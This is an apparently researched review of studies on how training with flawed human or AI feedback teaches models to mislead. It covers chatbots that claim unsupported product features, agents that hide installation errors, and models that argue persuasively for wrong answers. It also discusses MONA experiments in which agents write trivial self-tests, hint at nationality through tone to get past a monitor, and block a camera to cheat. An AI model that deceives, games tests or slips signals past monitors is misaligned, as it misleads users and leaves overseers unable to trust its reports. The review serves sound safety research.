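The training experiments involved no people. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, played the customer, judged the service and simulated the outcomes. It compared conversations from two shops and chose the more satisfactory one. 10,000 such comparisons were used to train a much smaller chatbot. In one condition, the judge chose without knowing the outcome, as in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the other, which Liang and colleagues call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), it first saw a simulated outcome of the purchase.

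They trained the chatbots with two algorithms. DPO learns directly from the stored comparisons. PPO first trains a reward model on them, and the chatbot then keeps producing new replies for that model to score. The results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1, were:

| Algorithm | Judge's feedback | Mean rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
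| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

A rating of 0.97 is about 4.9 on the original five-point scale. But a utility of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that didn't meet their need, since only such a purchase scores below zero. They would have been better off buying nothing. Ratings rose steadily during training as utility fell, and the same happened when the chatbot recommended restaurants or online courses.

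PPO produced significantly lower utility than DPO under immediate feedback, probably because PPO keeps testing new replies and so has more chances to find ones that the judge overrates.

Training on immediate feedback in the shop also hurt Llama-3-8B's performance outside shopping. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up facts, its question-answering accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.50. After training with hindsight, it was 0.58.

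### What 200 people did

These results could have been specific to the simulated judge, so Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people in the United States through the research platform Prolific. They used ten shopping scenarios and two versions of Llama-3-8B. Both versions were trained with DPO on simulated feedback, one with immediate ratings and the other with hindsight ratings. Each person saw one scenario and one chatbot, so ten people tried each combination.

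Participants could ask about the required feature or the price, and the chatbot answered from a prepared set of replies. Participants then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Afterward, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, while those who hadn't bought anything learned nothing new. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which determined the regret rate.

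| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Before people knew the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost equally. The worse chatbot scored 0.05 higher, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. An overseer choosing between them on these ratings could not have told that one led people into bad purchases. Once people knew the outcome, they rated the better chatbot more than a point higher.

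Among people who used the chatbot trained on hindsight, those who gave higher immediate ratings tended to have made better purchases (p = 0.0005). For the other chatbot, immediate ratings and utility had no significant correlation (p = 0.47). If each test covered 100 people, the correlations were about 0.34 and at most 0.07, so even the hindsight-trained chatbot's ratings were only a rough guide to how good a purchase was.

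The hindsight-trained chatbot did much better on utility and later ratings, and its advantage was consistent across the scenarios. But people in the same scenario with the same chatbot received replies from the same prepared set, so the study provides less independent evidence than 200 separate conversations would. The study also didn't include the chatbot as it was before training, so the human results can't show how much of the gap came from immediate feedback making the chatbot worse and how much from hindsight making it better.

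### Why the error grows

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, supplies the missing comparison. Its title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to its truth. The researchers reused the shopping scenario and varied whether the chatbot's table listed the required feature as present, absent or unspecified for the cheapest product. They then recorded how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature.

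| Feature in the chatbot's table | Claimed present before RLHF | Claimed present after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common in the test, so when the chatbot said yes, its table supported the claim about 73% of the time before training and only 39% afterwards. A customer who had learned how far to trust a yes from the untrained chatbot would be badly misled by the trained one.

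The researchers also asked the chatbot multiple-choice questions about the products and measured the probability it gave to each answer. After training, its claims to customers followed those probabilities much less closely than before, so the training hadn't simply made it worse at identifying the facts.

Training makes the chatbot give misleading false answers more often, so the average error in the ratings grows even though the raters are no worse at judging. The largest possible error, which sets the worst-case bound on lost return, stays the same because a particular false answer misleads a customer just as much before training as after.

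An overseer who fact-checked each sentence separately would miss some of the new errors, because they involve paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. An example is praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. *Machine Bullshit* estimates that paltering lowered a customer's utility by 0.49 before RLHF and by 0.89 after it. These estimates are less certain than the counts of false claims, because a language model labeled which replies contained paltering. Its labels matched those of the majority of human annotators fairly well, but the annotators often disagreed about what counted as misleading.

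Similar patterns appear where the audience isn't a customer rating a service. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies the same reasoning to chat assistants' tendency to agree with users' mistakes, which often gets worse after training on human preferences. *Position* (2026) describes a more serious example, reports of assistants that kept affirming users' unusual beliefs while the users were frightened or unsure about them. Such replies can score well at the time because they feel supportive.

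The shopping results may not apply to every overseer. The customer made a mistake because they lacked a fact that was in the chatbot's table from the start. An overseer with the same table could have marked down the false answer at once, without predicting anything. The experiments are strong evidence about raters who depend on the agent for their information, but weaker evidence about overseers who know the facts and still have to work out where an action will lead.

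### What the simulated outcome has to get right

With simulated hindsight, the rater relies on a simulator's forecast of the outcome instead of their own. The forecast doesn't have to be perfect, because the chatbot can't improve it through persuasion. When Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the small model they were training, utility under PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

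But the simulator does have to be roughly right. Suppose that, with probability e, it wrongly reports that a television has 8K. Buying that television then appears to be worth 2e − 1, the same formula as for a customer's belief q. If e is above a half, hindsight feedback favours the false answer as well. The chatbot can't raise e for a given television, but it can learn to recommend the kinds of product for which e is already high. The shop is a weak test of this danger, because the simulator only has to determine whether a product has a listed feature. Predicting the results of medical or career advice would be far harder.

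How much of the future the simulator shows also matters. Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater sees N steps of what follows, the estimated difference in utility between two policies is off by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward)/(1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, 20 steps leave a possible error of 1.1 out of a maximum return of 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same 20 steps leave a possible error of 81 out of 100, and reducing it to 11% of the maximum, as in the first case, takes about 220 steps. The shopping experiments cover one purchase and one check of the requirement, so they don't test advice whose effects take months to appear.

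The judge also has to see the relevant part of the outcome. In most of the experiments, the judge learned only about the product the customer had bought, which Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight. One chatbot trained this way had two dishwashers with adjustable racks to offer, at $770 and $950. It told the customer that only the $950 one had them. The customer bought that one and it met the requirement, so the judge had no reason to complain, although the utility was 0.81 instead of 1. When the judge saw the full information, which they call oracle hindsight, ratings and utility rose together.

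The outcome depends on what the customer decides, so a simulator has to predict people as well as products. Liang and colleagues tested their model's predictions of people on ten scenarios with 30 people each. The model picked the same shop as the majority in all ten and matched people's purchasing decisions 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten is encouraging but compatible with a true rate as low as about 75%. The majority choice of 30 people also varies less than any one person's choice.

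Later work suggests that simulated customers are less realistic in longer conversations. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people on airline and retail service tasks. The simulated customers volunteered more information, complained less, and generally rated the service more favourably than people did. The same service agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users made an agent look worse than it was on the hardest tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones, so subtracting a constant would not correct the results.

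These findings affect any method that trains on simulated reactions. *CollabLLM* (2025), for example, scores a chatbot's reply by simulating the rest of the conversation and judging how well it goes. Rewarding outcomes can also bring back the incentive for reward hacking, even when the simulator is accurate.

### Ratings revised two days later

Outside the simulated shop, people can act on a chatbot's advice and then judge it again. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people install a browser extension that asked them to rate their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When a related email arrived later, the extension asked whether they would now rate the conversation differently. Over two weeks, it collected both ratings for 71 conversations, on average 44 hours apart.

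In 40 conversations, people changed their rating of how much they trusted the answer, and in 32 of those they lowered it. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed. Another raised a rating after reading several papers on the subject, so the first judgement wasn't always too generous.

The drop in trust was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it was the only significant change among the five qualities the researchers compared. Most of the conversations were about homework, and an email on the same subject isn't proof that anyone had acted on the advice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also had no independent measure of how things turned out, so they can't tell whether the later ratings were more accurate or reflected hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that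 one could have predicted it. An overseer with that bias might mark down a sensible answer because of bad luck. The shopping study avoids this problem in its main comparison because it measures utility separately from what people say about the service.

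## Raters who see only part of the work or lack time to check it

Besides making wrong predictions, raters misjudge finished work when they can't see all of it or don't have time to check it. Specialists can also be confidently wrong about work they do every day. The customers in the simulated shop couldn't see all of the work, since only the chatbot could see the product table.

### Guessing the part that is out of sight

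In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a rater who compares two runs of an agent but sees only a record of each, such as a log file. From the record o, the rater judges how likely each possible course of events s is. If B(s|o) is that probability and G(s) is the true return of those events, the run appears to be worth

Σ B(s|o) × G(s)

The rater usually prefers the run that appears to have the higher return, and chooses less reliably when the two returns appear close. With enough of these comparisons, ordinary RLHF produces an agent that maximises the apparent return.

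In one of their examples, an assistant installs software. Installing a driver is worth 1. The assistant can then stop, or try to install a second program, which is worth 10 if it works and −5 if it fails. If it tries with error messages switched off, a failure is worth −6, because the user dislikes not being told. The rater sees only the log. If the log shows only the driver, the rater has to guess whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure.

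| Assistant's plan | True return, 50% chance of success | Apparent return, rater 50% suspicious | True return, 10% chance of success | Apparent return, rater 90% suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try, with errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try, with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When half of all attempts succeed, the best plan is to attempt the task and show any errors. A hidden failure has a true return of 1 − 5 − 1 = −5, but a rater who thinks a bare log has a 50% chance of concealing a failure values it at −2. The rater gives a visible failure its true value of −4. Hiding errors therefore looks best, and training favours it unless the rater is more than 83% sure that a bare log conceals a failure.

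When only one installation attempt in ten succeeds, the assistant should stop after installing the driver. But a rater who is 90% suspicious thinks an honest stop is probably a cover-up. The assistant then learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the error message shows that it isn't hiding anything. No level of suspicion leads to the right behaviour at these odds, because below 83% the assistant goes back to hiding errors.

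Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation. The trained policy makes the rater overestimate its return by more, on average, than the best policy does, and its apparent return is higher. The second failure is overjustification, in which the trained policy makes the rater underestimate its return by less than the best policy does, but at the expense of the true return. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that if the best policy doesn't look best to the rater, any inferior policy that does must show at least one of the two failures. The proof assumes that the same situation always leaves the same record.

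The discrepancy would disappear on average if the rater knew the assistant's exact policy, including how often it hides failures, and reasoned perfectly from the log. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

The raters in this model judge a run after seeing its log. An overseer who approves actions in advance is in a better position, at least for hidden errors. If they can read the command, they can see that it switches off the error messages and mark it down. If they can't tell the two commands apart, they have to give both the same score, so training neither rewards nor discourages hiding errors. They may still approve an installation that is bound to fail if they can't see that a required driver is missing.

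### When more feedback doesn't help

Even a designer who knows exactly what the rater believes and has unlimited comparisons sometimes cannot correct for the rater's limited view, because the feedback depends on the true return only through the averages in the formula above.

In the software example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant switched off the error messages. Suppose the rater considers both cases equally likely, and a success is really worth 10 in either. An algorithm that learns from the ratings can't distinguish these values from 0 with errors shown and 20 with errors hidden, because the average is 10 either way. If it learns the values 0 and 20, it will train the assistant to hide errors after all.

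In general, let B be a matrix with a row for each possible record and a column for each possible course of events. Each entry is the probability the rater assigns to that course of events after seeing that record. Adding G′ to the true return leaves every rating unchanged if B·G′ = 0. Lang and colleagues prove that the ratings determine the return, up to a constant, exactly when zero is the only G′ that satisfies this equation and can arise from rewards for individual states.

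Another of their examples meets this condition. A successful installation leaves no trace unless the assistant writes a long log, which the user would rather not read. Installing without the log is the best choice, but ordinary training never picks it, because a success looks the same as not trying and a failure leaves an error message. An algorithm can still recover the true return from the ratings if it is given an accurate model of how the rater interprets a lack of output.

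Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters in four cases, two from each example. Ordinary training chose the wrong policy in all four. An algorithm that knew the rater's exact beliefs chose the right one in three, although they attributed one of these to luck. They also proved that small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred return, as long as the ratings contain enough information to determine that return. It is unclear how a designer would learn a real person's beliefs even approximately, since people don't assign probabilities to every possible state of a complex system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to them.

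### Three minutes to check an argument

Showing raters all of the work helps only if they have time to look at it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using language models with 7 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards.

In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They had the story, but would have needed to read more than 1,000 words a minute to finish it. In the second task, the model wrote a Python program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could write their own tests and run the program. To establish the right answers, the researchers relied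 on readers with no time limit for the stories and a much larger set of tests for each program.

The researchers compared each model's work before and after RLHF. For the story questions, they tried one reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments and another trained on the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

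| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. When raters choose between two answers, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance.

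The raters tried as hard as before, but the work had become harder to judge. They used the full three minutes on the story questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540). The trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and backed them with selective or invented evidence. Its programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, correctness improved and the model's mistakes misled people far less often.

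Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later criticized this training setup in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that it had cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, 86 to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer during training. The reward models never saw the stories. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its reward only by seeming convincing. Cuts also affected about a third of the programming problems. Wen's team replied that they had limited the reward models' information by design, because real raters have limited information too.

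Chandna and colleagues then repeated the story task with general preferences, using the newer Llama 3.1. They gave Llama and the reward model the full stories, and had Llama reason before answering. Llama's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again, Llama learned little, but it didn't repeat the pattern from their re-run of the original setup, where accuracy fell as reward rose. They tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human ratings. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

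The human ratings remain good evidence that people under time pressure accept many wrong answers if the arguments are polished. It is much less certain how often ordinary training produces such arguments, and this may depend on whether the agent can do the task honestly. A model that could read the story got more reward by finding the answer, while one that couldn't read it could only try to persuade. Overseers short of time should therefore worry most about tasks the agent can't do.

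Approval-based training makes the shortage of time worse because the overseer scores individual steps. At ten minutes a step, an overseer would need almost 17 hours to score a 100-step task.

### Experts estimating their own speed

Knowing a field well doesn't guarantee accurate judgement about it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in their own projects, where they had an average of five years' experience. Each task took about two hours and was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools.

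The developers' tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Before starting, the developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts also predicted a cut, with economists forecasting 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

The trial measured estimates of time saved, not approval of actions, and developers may have had other reasons to like working with AI. But to estimate time saved, they had to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and overseers need to do the same. A developer who has finished a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it. Under decoupled approval, the overseer is in a similar position when scoring an action that the agent didn't carry out. The developers' estimate changed by only 4 percentage points over the study, so doing the work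 helped them little when they couldn't see the alternative.

This error would matter for approval because it affected the comparison between the options. An overseer who cared only about speed and shared the developers' beliefs would have approved of using AI, even though working without it was faster on average.

The developers' judgement of individual tasks may have been better. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post, reanalysed data from a second METR trial. AI sped up work by 6% overall, but by 12% on the tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving. This suggests that developers could partly tell where AI would help most, even if they misjudged how much.

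The size of the original slowdown is uncertain. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows that the same 246 tasks yield either a 19% slowdown or a 24% increase in hours, depending on the averaging method. With a statistical method suited to so few developers, the range of plausible effects just includes zero. But even if AI had made no difference, the developers' estimate of a 20% saving would have been too high.

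Newer tools have probably reversed the slowdown. In a second trial, which began in August 2025, METR (February 2026) estimated that AI cut completion times by 18% for ten developers from the first study and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true savings are probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI, and 30 to 50% held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Developers who used several AI agents at once also had trouble recording how long each task took.

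The first trial is therefore weak evidence about whether AI saves developers time today. It is better evidence that experts can't be relied on to notice such an effect themselves, and METR still treats self-reports cautiously for this reason. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (May 2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents reported a smaller increase in the value of their work, by a factor of 1.4 to 2 depending on the wording. Seven people gave answers of at least ten for two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have learned to correct for the bias, or they may have overcorrected. The survey did not measure how fast respondents actually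 worked, so their answers can't be checked against their real speeds.

### What agreement between experts is worth

Designers rarely know the right score for a long piece of work, so they often check whether a second expert gives the same score. How often experts agree depends heavily on what they have to decide.

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare finished work, such as reports and spreadsheets, without knowing whether a person or an AI had made it. The tasks took an expert seven hours on average, and each comparison took over an hour. Even so, the experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

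Raters agree far more often when someone has divided the judgement into narrow questions. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, raters decided whether a piece of work met one specific requirement at a time, and agreed on 99.8% of decisions. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two people checked 216 recorded runs of computer-using agents against safety criteria written for each case, and agreed on 210. These results suggest people can apply clear criteria consistently, even to long tasks. But someone has to choose the criteria first, and agreement about whether a run meets them can't show whether the criteria cover everything that matters.

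Agreement can be turned into an estimate of accuracy only by making assumptions. Suppose two graders each pick the better piece of work with probability a, there are no ties, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

a² + (1 − a)²

A rate of 71% is then equally consistent with each being right about 82% of the time or wrong about 82% of the time.

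The programming raters in the study by Wen and colleagues probably tended to misjudge the same programs. Their verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another, but only at 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If the program's correctness were the only thing linking two raters' verdicts, those verdicts would correlate at about 0.49², or 0.24. The raters probably agreed so often partly because they ran similar simple tests and missed the same faults. A designer who looked only at their agreement would have overestimated their accuracy.

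A single judge can also be consistent without being right. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports on a language model that judged 2,160 customer service episodes twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. Its verdicts matched the benchmark's own scoring in only 49 to 68% of episodes, depending on the type of service and the agent, a gap that asking the same judge again would not have revealed.

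Experts may also recognise good work even when they disagree about whether to accept it. METR (March 2026) asked four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, to review proposed changes without knowing who had written them. These included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47, but they rated about 85% as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable, so much of the disagreement was about the last details. They were also reviewing old problems without their usual automatic checks.

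The same maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. After correcting for how strictly the maintainers judged human work, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the automatic tests. Some were badly written, some broke other parts of the program, and some didn't solve the problem. Unlike human developers, the models had no chance to revise their work after feedback. The result still supports the case for human approval, because the experts found faults that the tests had missed.

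A stricter check is to compare experts' early scores with later results. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, did this for research ideas about language models, some written by experts and some by an AI system. Expert reviewers had already scored the ideas on paper. The researchers then recruited 43 people to carry out one idea each, which took them 103 hours on average, and other experts scored the finished projects. Neither group knew whether an idea came from a person or the AI.

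| Average score out of 10 | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas as written proposals. They scored lower after the projects were carried out, though with only 43 projects this difference could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores also fell more than the human ideas' scores, and that is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003 for effectiveness and 0.004 overall). Early and late scores for individual ideas were weakly correlated in most cases. Noise must explain some of that weakness, because different people gave the two sets of scores and reviewers often disagree.

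The experts were judging ideas in their own field and had read the whole proposal, but they still favoured the group that turned out no better. They did so even though nobody had trained the AI system on their scores. Noise can't explain why they overrated one group so much more than the other.

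## MONA: training on predictions of deliberately limited quality

An overseer who misjudges actions will train a worse agent, but an agent that wastes time on useless steps does less damage than one that has learned a long harmful plan nobody noticed. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) so that an overseer's mistakes mostly lower the agent's performance. They tested it with approvers whose judgement they had deliberately limited. All of these approvers were programs, so the experiments can't show how well people would judge actions.

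### What flows back to an early step

In each state s, a MONA agent picks the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where r is the environment's reward for the present step and A is the overseer's prediction of how much the action will help later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the rewards that the agent actually goes on to collect take the place of A.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps to get a high return. Typically an early step sets up a trick and a later one collects the reward. The early step earns nothing by itself, so MONA reinforces it only if the overseer approves of it.

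Farquhar and colleagues formalize this with causal influence diagrams, which show what an action can affect and which of those effects count towards the agent's objective. An agent has an incentive to control something only if that thing lies on a path from the action to a score that counts. For an ordinary agent, these paths run through every later state and reward, while for a MONA agent they stop at the current step's reward and approval. A MONA agent therefore still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval, but not to act now in order to raise later scores.

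MONA can still produce a harmful plan if the overseer wrongly favours enough of its steps. Suppose a plan takes five steps, and the overseer has a 10% chance of ranking each one above the sensible alternative. If those errors are independent, the chance that the overseer favours all five is 1 in 100,000. Under ordinary training, by contrast, a large enough reward at the end can outweigh the overseer's disapproval of the early steps. MONA gives much less protection when a single misconception makes all five steps look sensible.

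### Correct tests that check too little

In the coding experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. A frozen copy of the same model graded the tests. Each test got 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. The grade was the average of these scores. The grader ignored coverage, so ten copies of one correct test got full marks. This setup imitates an overseer who relies partly on the agent to measure its own work.

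The program earned the fraction of the tests it passed, minus 0.002 for every character of code. The grade for the tests themselves counted a tenth as much. Suppose that a program passes eight out of ten varied tests, but all ten copies of an easy one. Leaving aside the length penalty, the total reward is 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 with the varied tests and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 with the easy ones. In ordinary training, the extra 0.2 reinforces the decision to write easy tests. A MONA agent receives 0.1 for writing either set, so it has no reason to prefer the easy ones.

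After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. That program was eight characters shorter than one that sorts, which raised its reward by 0.016. Later in training, the ordinary agent mostly wrote programs that returned a constant. The MONA agent sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents scored higher on the tests they wrote themselves, while the MONA agents did better on good tests that the researchers held back.

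Gemini was already good at problems like these, so Farquhar and colleagues instructed it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions. Without that instruction, ordinary training still led to hacking, but the MONA agent had nothing new to learn. The MONA agent's improvement therefore shows that it could overcome an artificial handicap, but it is weak evidence that such a narrow approver can help an agent learn something its developers haven't already taught it.

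### A loan monitor that made little difference

The second experiment used invented loan applications. The decision marked as correct was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, and an applicant's cash flow pointed to that decision in 70% of cases. Gemini first summarised an application and then decided from the summary alone. It received 1 point if its decision matched the one marked as correct and −1 otherwise, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A frozen copy of Gemini monitored the summaries and deducted up to 1 point for any reference to nationality.

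The ordinary agents scored well above 0.4, while the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002. These agents had learned to convey nationality through tone. One summary of a Welsh teacher's application presented a $5,000 loan as small compared with her income. For an otherwise identical English teacher, the summary warned that her thin margin needed careful consideration. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agents' reward fell sharply. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect their reward.

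The monitor's judgement mattered very little. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded references to nationality, but the ordinary agent still avoided them and hinted through tone. They suspect that Gemini was reluctant to mention nationality before the experiment. The monitor hardly ever had anything to penalise, so the MONA agents' good behaviour probably came from cutting the link between the loan decision and the summary. The experiment supports myopic optimisation but provides little evidence about how good approval has to be.

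### Adding noise to a correct value function

Only the third experiment varied the quality of approval directly. In Camera Dropbox, an agent on a grid of 16 squares can push two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 points for each step. The designers want only one box in the hole, but an agent that blocks the camera with a box can then push in both and score twice.

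To build the approver, the researchers worked out the best policy for a different reward, which gave 1 point for the first box and took away 1 for any further box. They used the value of each state under that policy as the approval. They then added random errors with a standard deviation of up to 0.9, and varied the optimisation horizon, which is the number of steps over which later rewards could count towards an earlier action.

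With exact approval and a one-step horizon, which is MONA, the agent behaved as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. Noisier approval made the one-step agent less reliable, but at each noise level, the agent still did the task well without hacking for at least one horizon length.

Noise hurts so much here because the step penalty is small. A move in the wrong direction wastes two steps, including the one that undoes it, and so lowers the total reward by only 0.02. If two moves differ by 0.02 and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.9, the better move gets the higher score about 51% of the time. A one-step agent then wanders almost at random. A longer horizon helps because the agent is optimized for the real reward for getting a box into the hole, but if the horizon is too long, it is also optimized for the reward for cheating.

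Farquhar and colleagues repeated the comparison with neural networks trained by PPO, running each method ten times, and found the same contrast. They also started MONA training from an agent that always cheated, and it unlearned the cheating about as quickly as a new agent learned the task. This is good evidence that MONA removes the incentive to hack rather than just keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

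### What the tolerance for bad approval rests on

The MONA paper concludes that "even inaccurate foresight works", but its three experiments include only some kinds of inaccuracy. The approvers in the coding and loan tasks ignored some relevant factors. The test grader, for example, ignored coverage, but it never scored narrow tests above varied ones. When two options receive the same approval, training gives a myopic agent no incentive to change its existing behavior, and Gemini's existing behavior was good enough. If the grader had given higher scores to short, repetitive tests because they were easier to check, the MONA agent would have learned to write them.

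An agent's habits can also be bad from the start. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), language models played text versions of small grid games used to test AI safety. Without any further training, the models earned high visible rewards while doing poorly on hidden safety goals. Training on the visible reward widened the gap, because the models settled on a strategy that earned high visible rewards before finding a safer one. A myopic agent will keep such a habit if its approver overlooks it.

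The errors in Camera Dropbox were random and centred on the right answer, so they didn't favour blocking the camera. A rater who mistook blocking the camera for a tidy way to store a box would consistently favour it. None of the three experiments tested an approver that consistently preferred a harmful step.

Even random errors in approval sometimes reduced safety as well as performance. An agent trained without approval needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it avoided hacking better than an agent trained with very noisy approval, presumably because some of the errors happened to favour the steps that lead to the hack.

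A designer who chooses a longer horizon to make up for noise also needs to know at what length hacking begins. The researchers could find this in their results because they knew what cheating looked like. Longer horizons were safe in a version where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, because the cheating took more steps. A designer who doesn't know what the hack will be can only guess how many steps it takes, and has to guess low.

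The researchers also chose the environments to produce hacking. They left out of the main results an environment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of signalling to each other but ended up bidding normally, as they did under MONA, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

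### A learned approver with very little training

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, by the independent researcher Nathan Heath, replaced the exact approver with a learned one. It used two logistic classifiers, a simple kind of statistical model, which took the time, state and action as inputs. One estimated the probability of the intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

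| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1 million |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% | About 1 million |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The figures for ordinary training and exact approval come from data that DeepMind released, so they confirm what the original runs found but are not an independent replication. Only the bottom row is a new result.

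An episode lasts up to 50 steps, so 1,536 steps are about 31 full-length episodes. The agent's average true return was −0.363. An agent that never gets a box into the hole receives −0.5, so this one was failing most of the time. Hacking is harder than the intended behaviour, because the agent has to block the camera and then get two boxes into the hole instead of one. If it got each box in independently 11.9% of the time, it would get both in only 1.4% of episodes, even with the camera already blocked.

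Heath acknowledges that the approval may have been too weak to teach the agent anything. The classifiers may have given nearly the same score to every action in a state, or ranked the actions badly. They may also have ranked the actions well, but the agent needed more training. Most settings had only one run, so luck could explain some of the differences between settings. None of the learned approvers led to strong hacking, but no run lasted longer than 3,072 steps.

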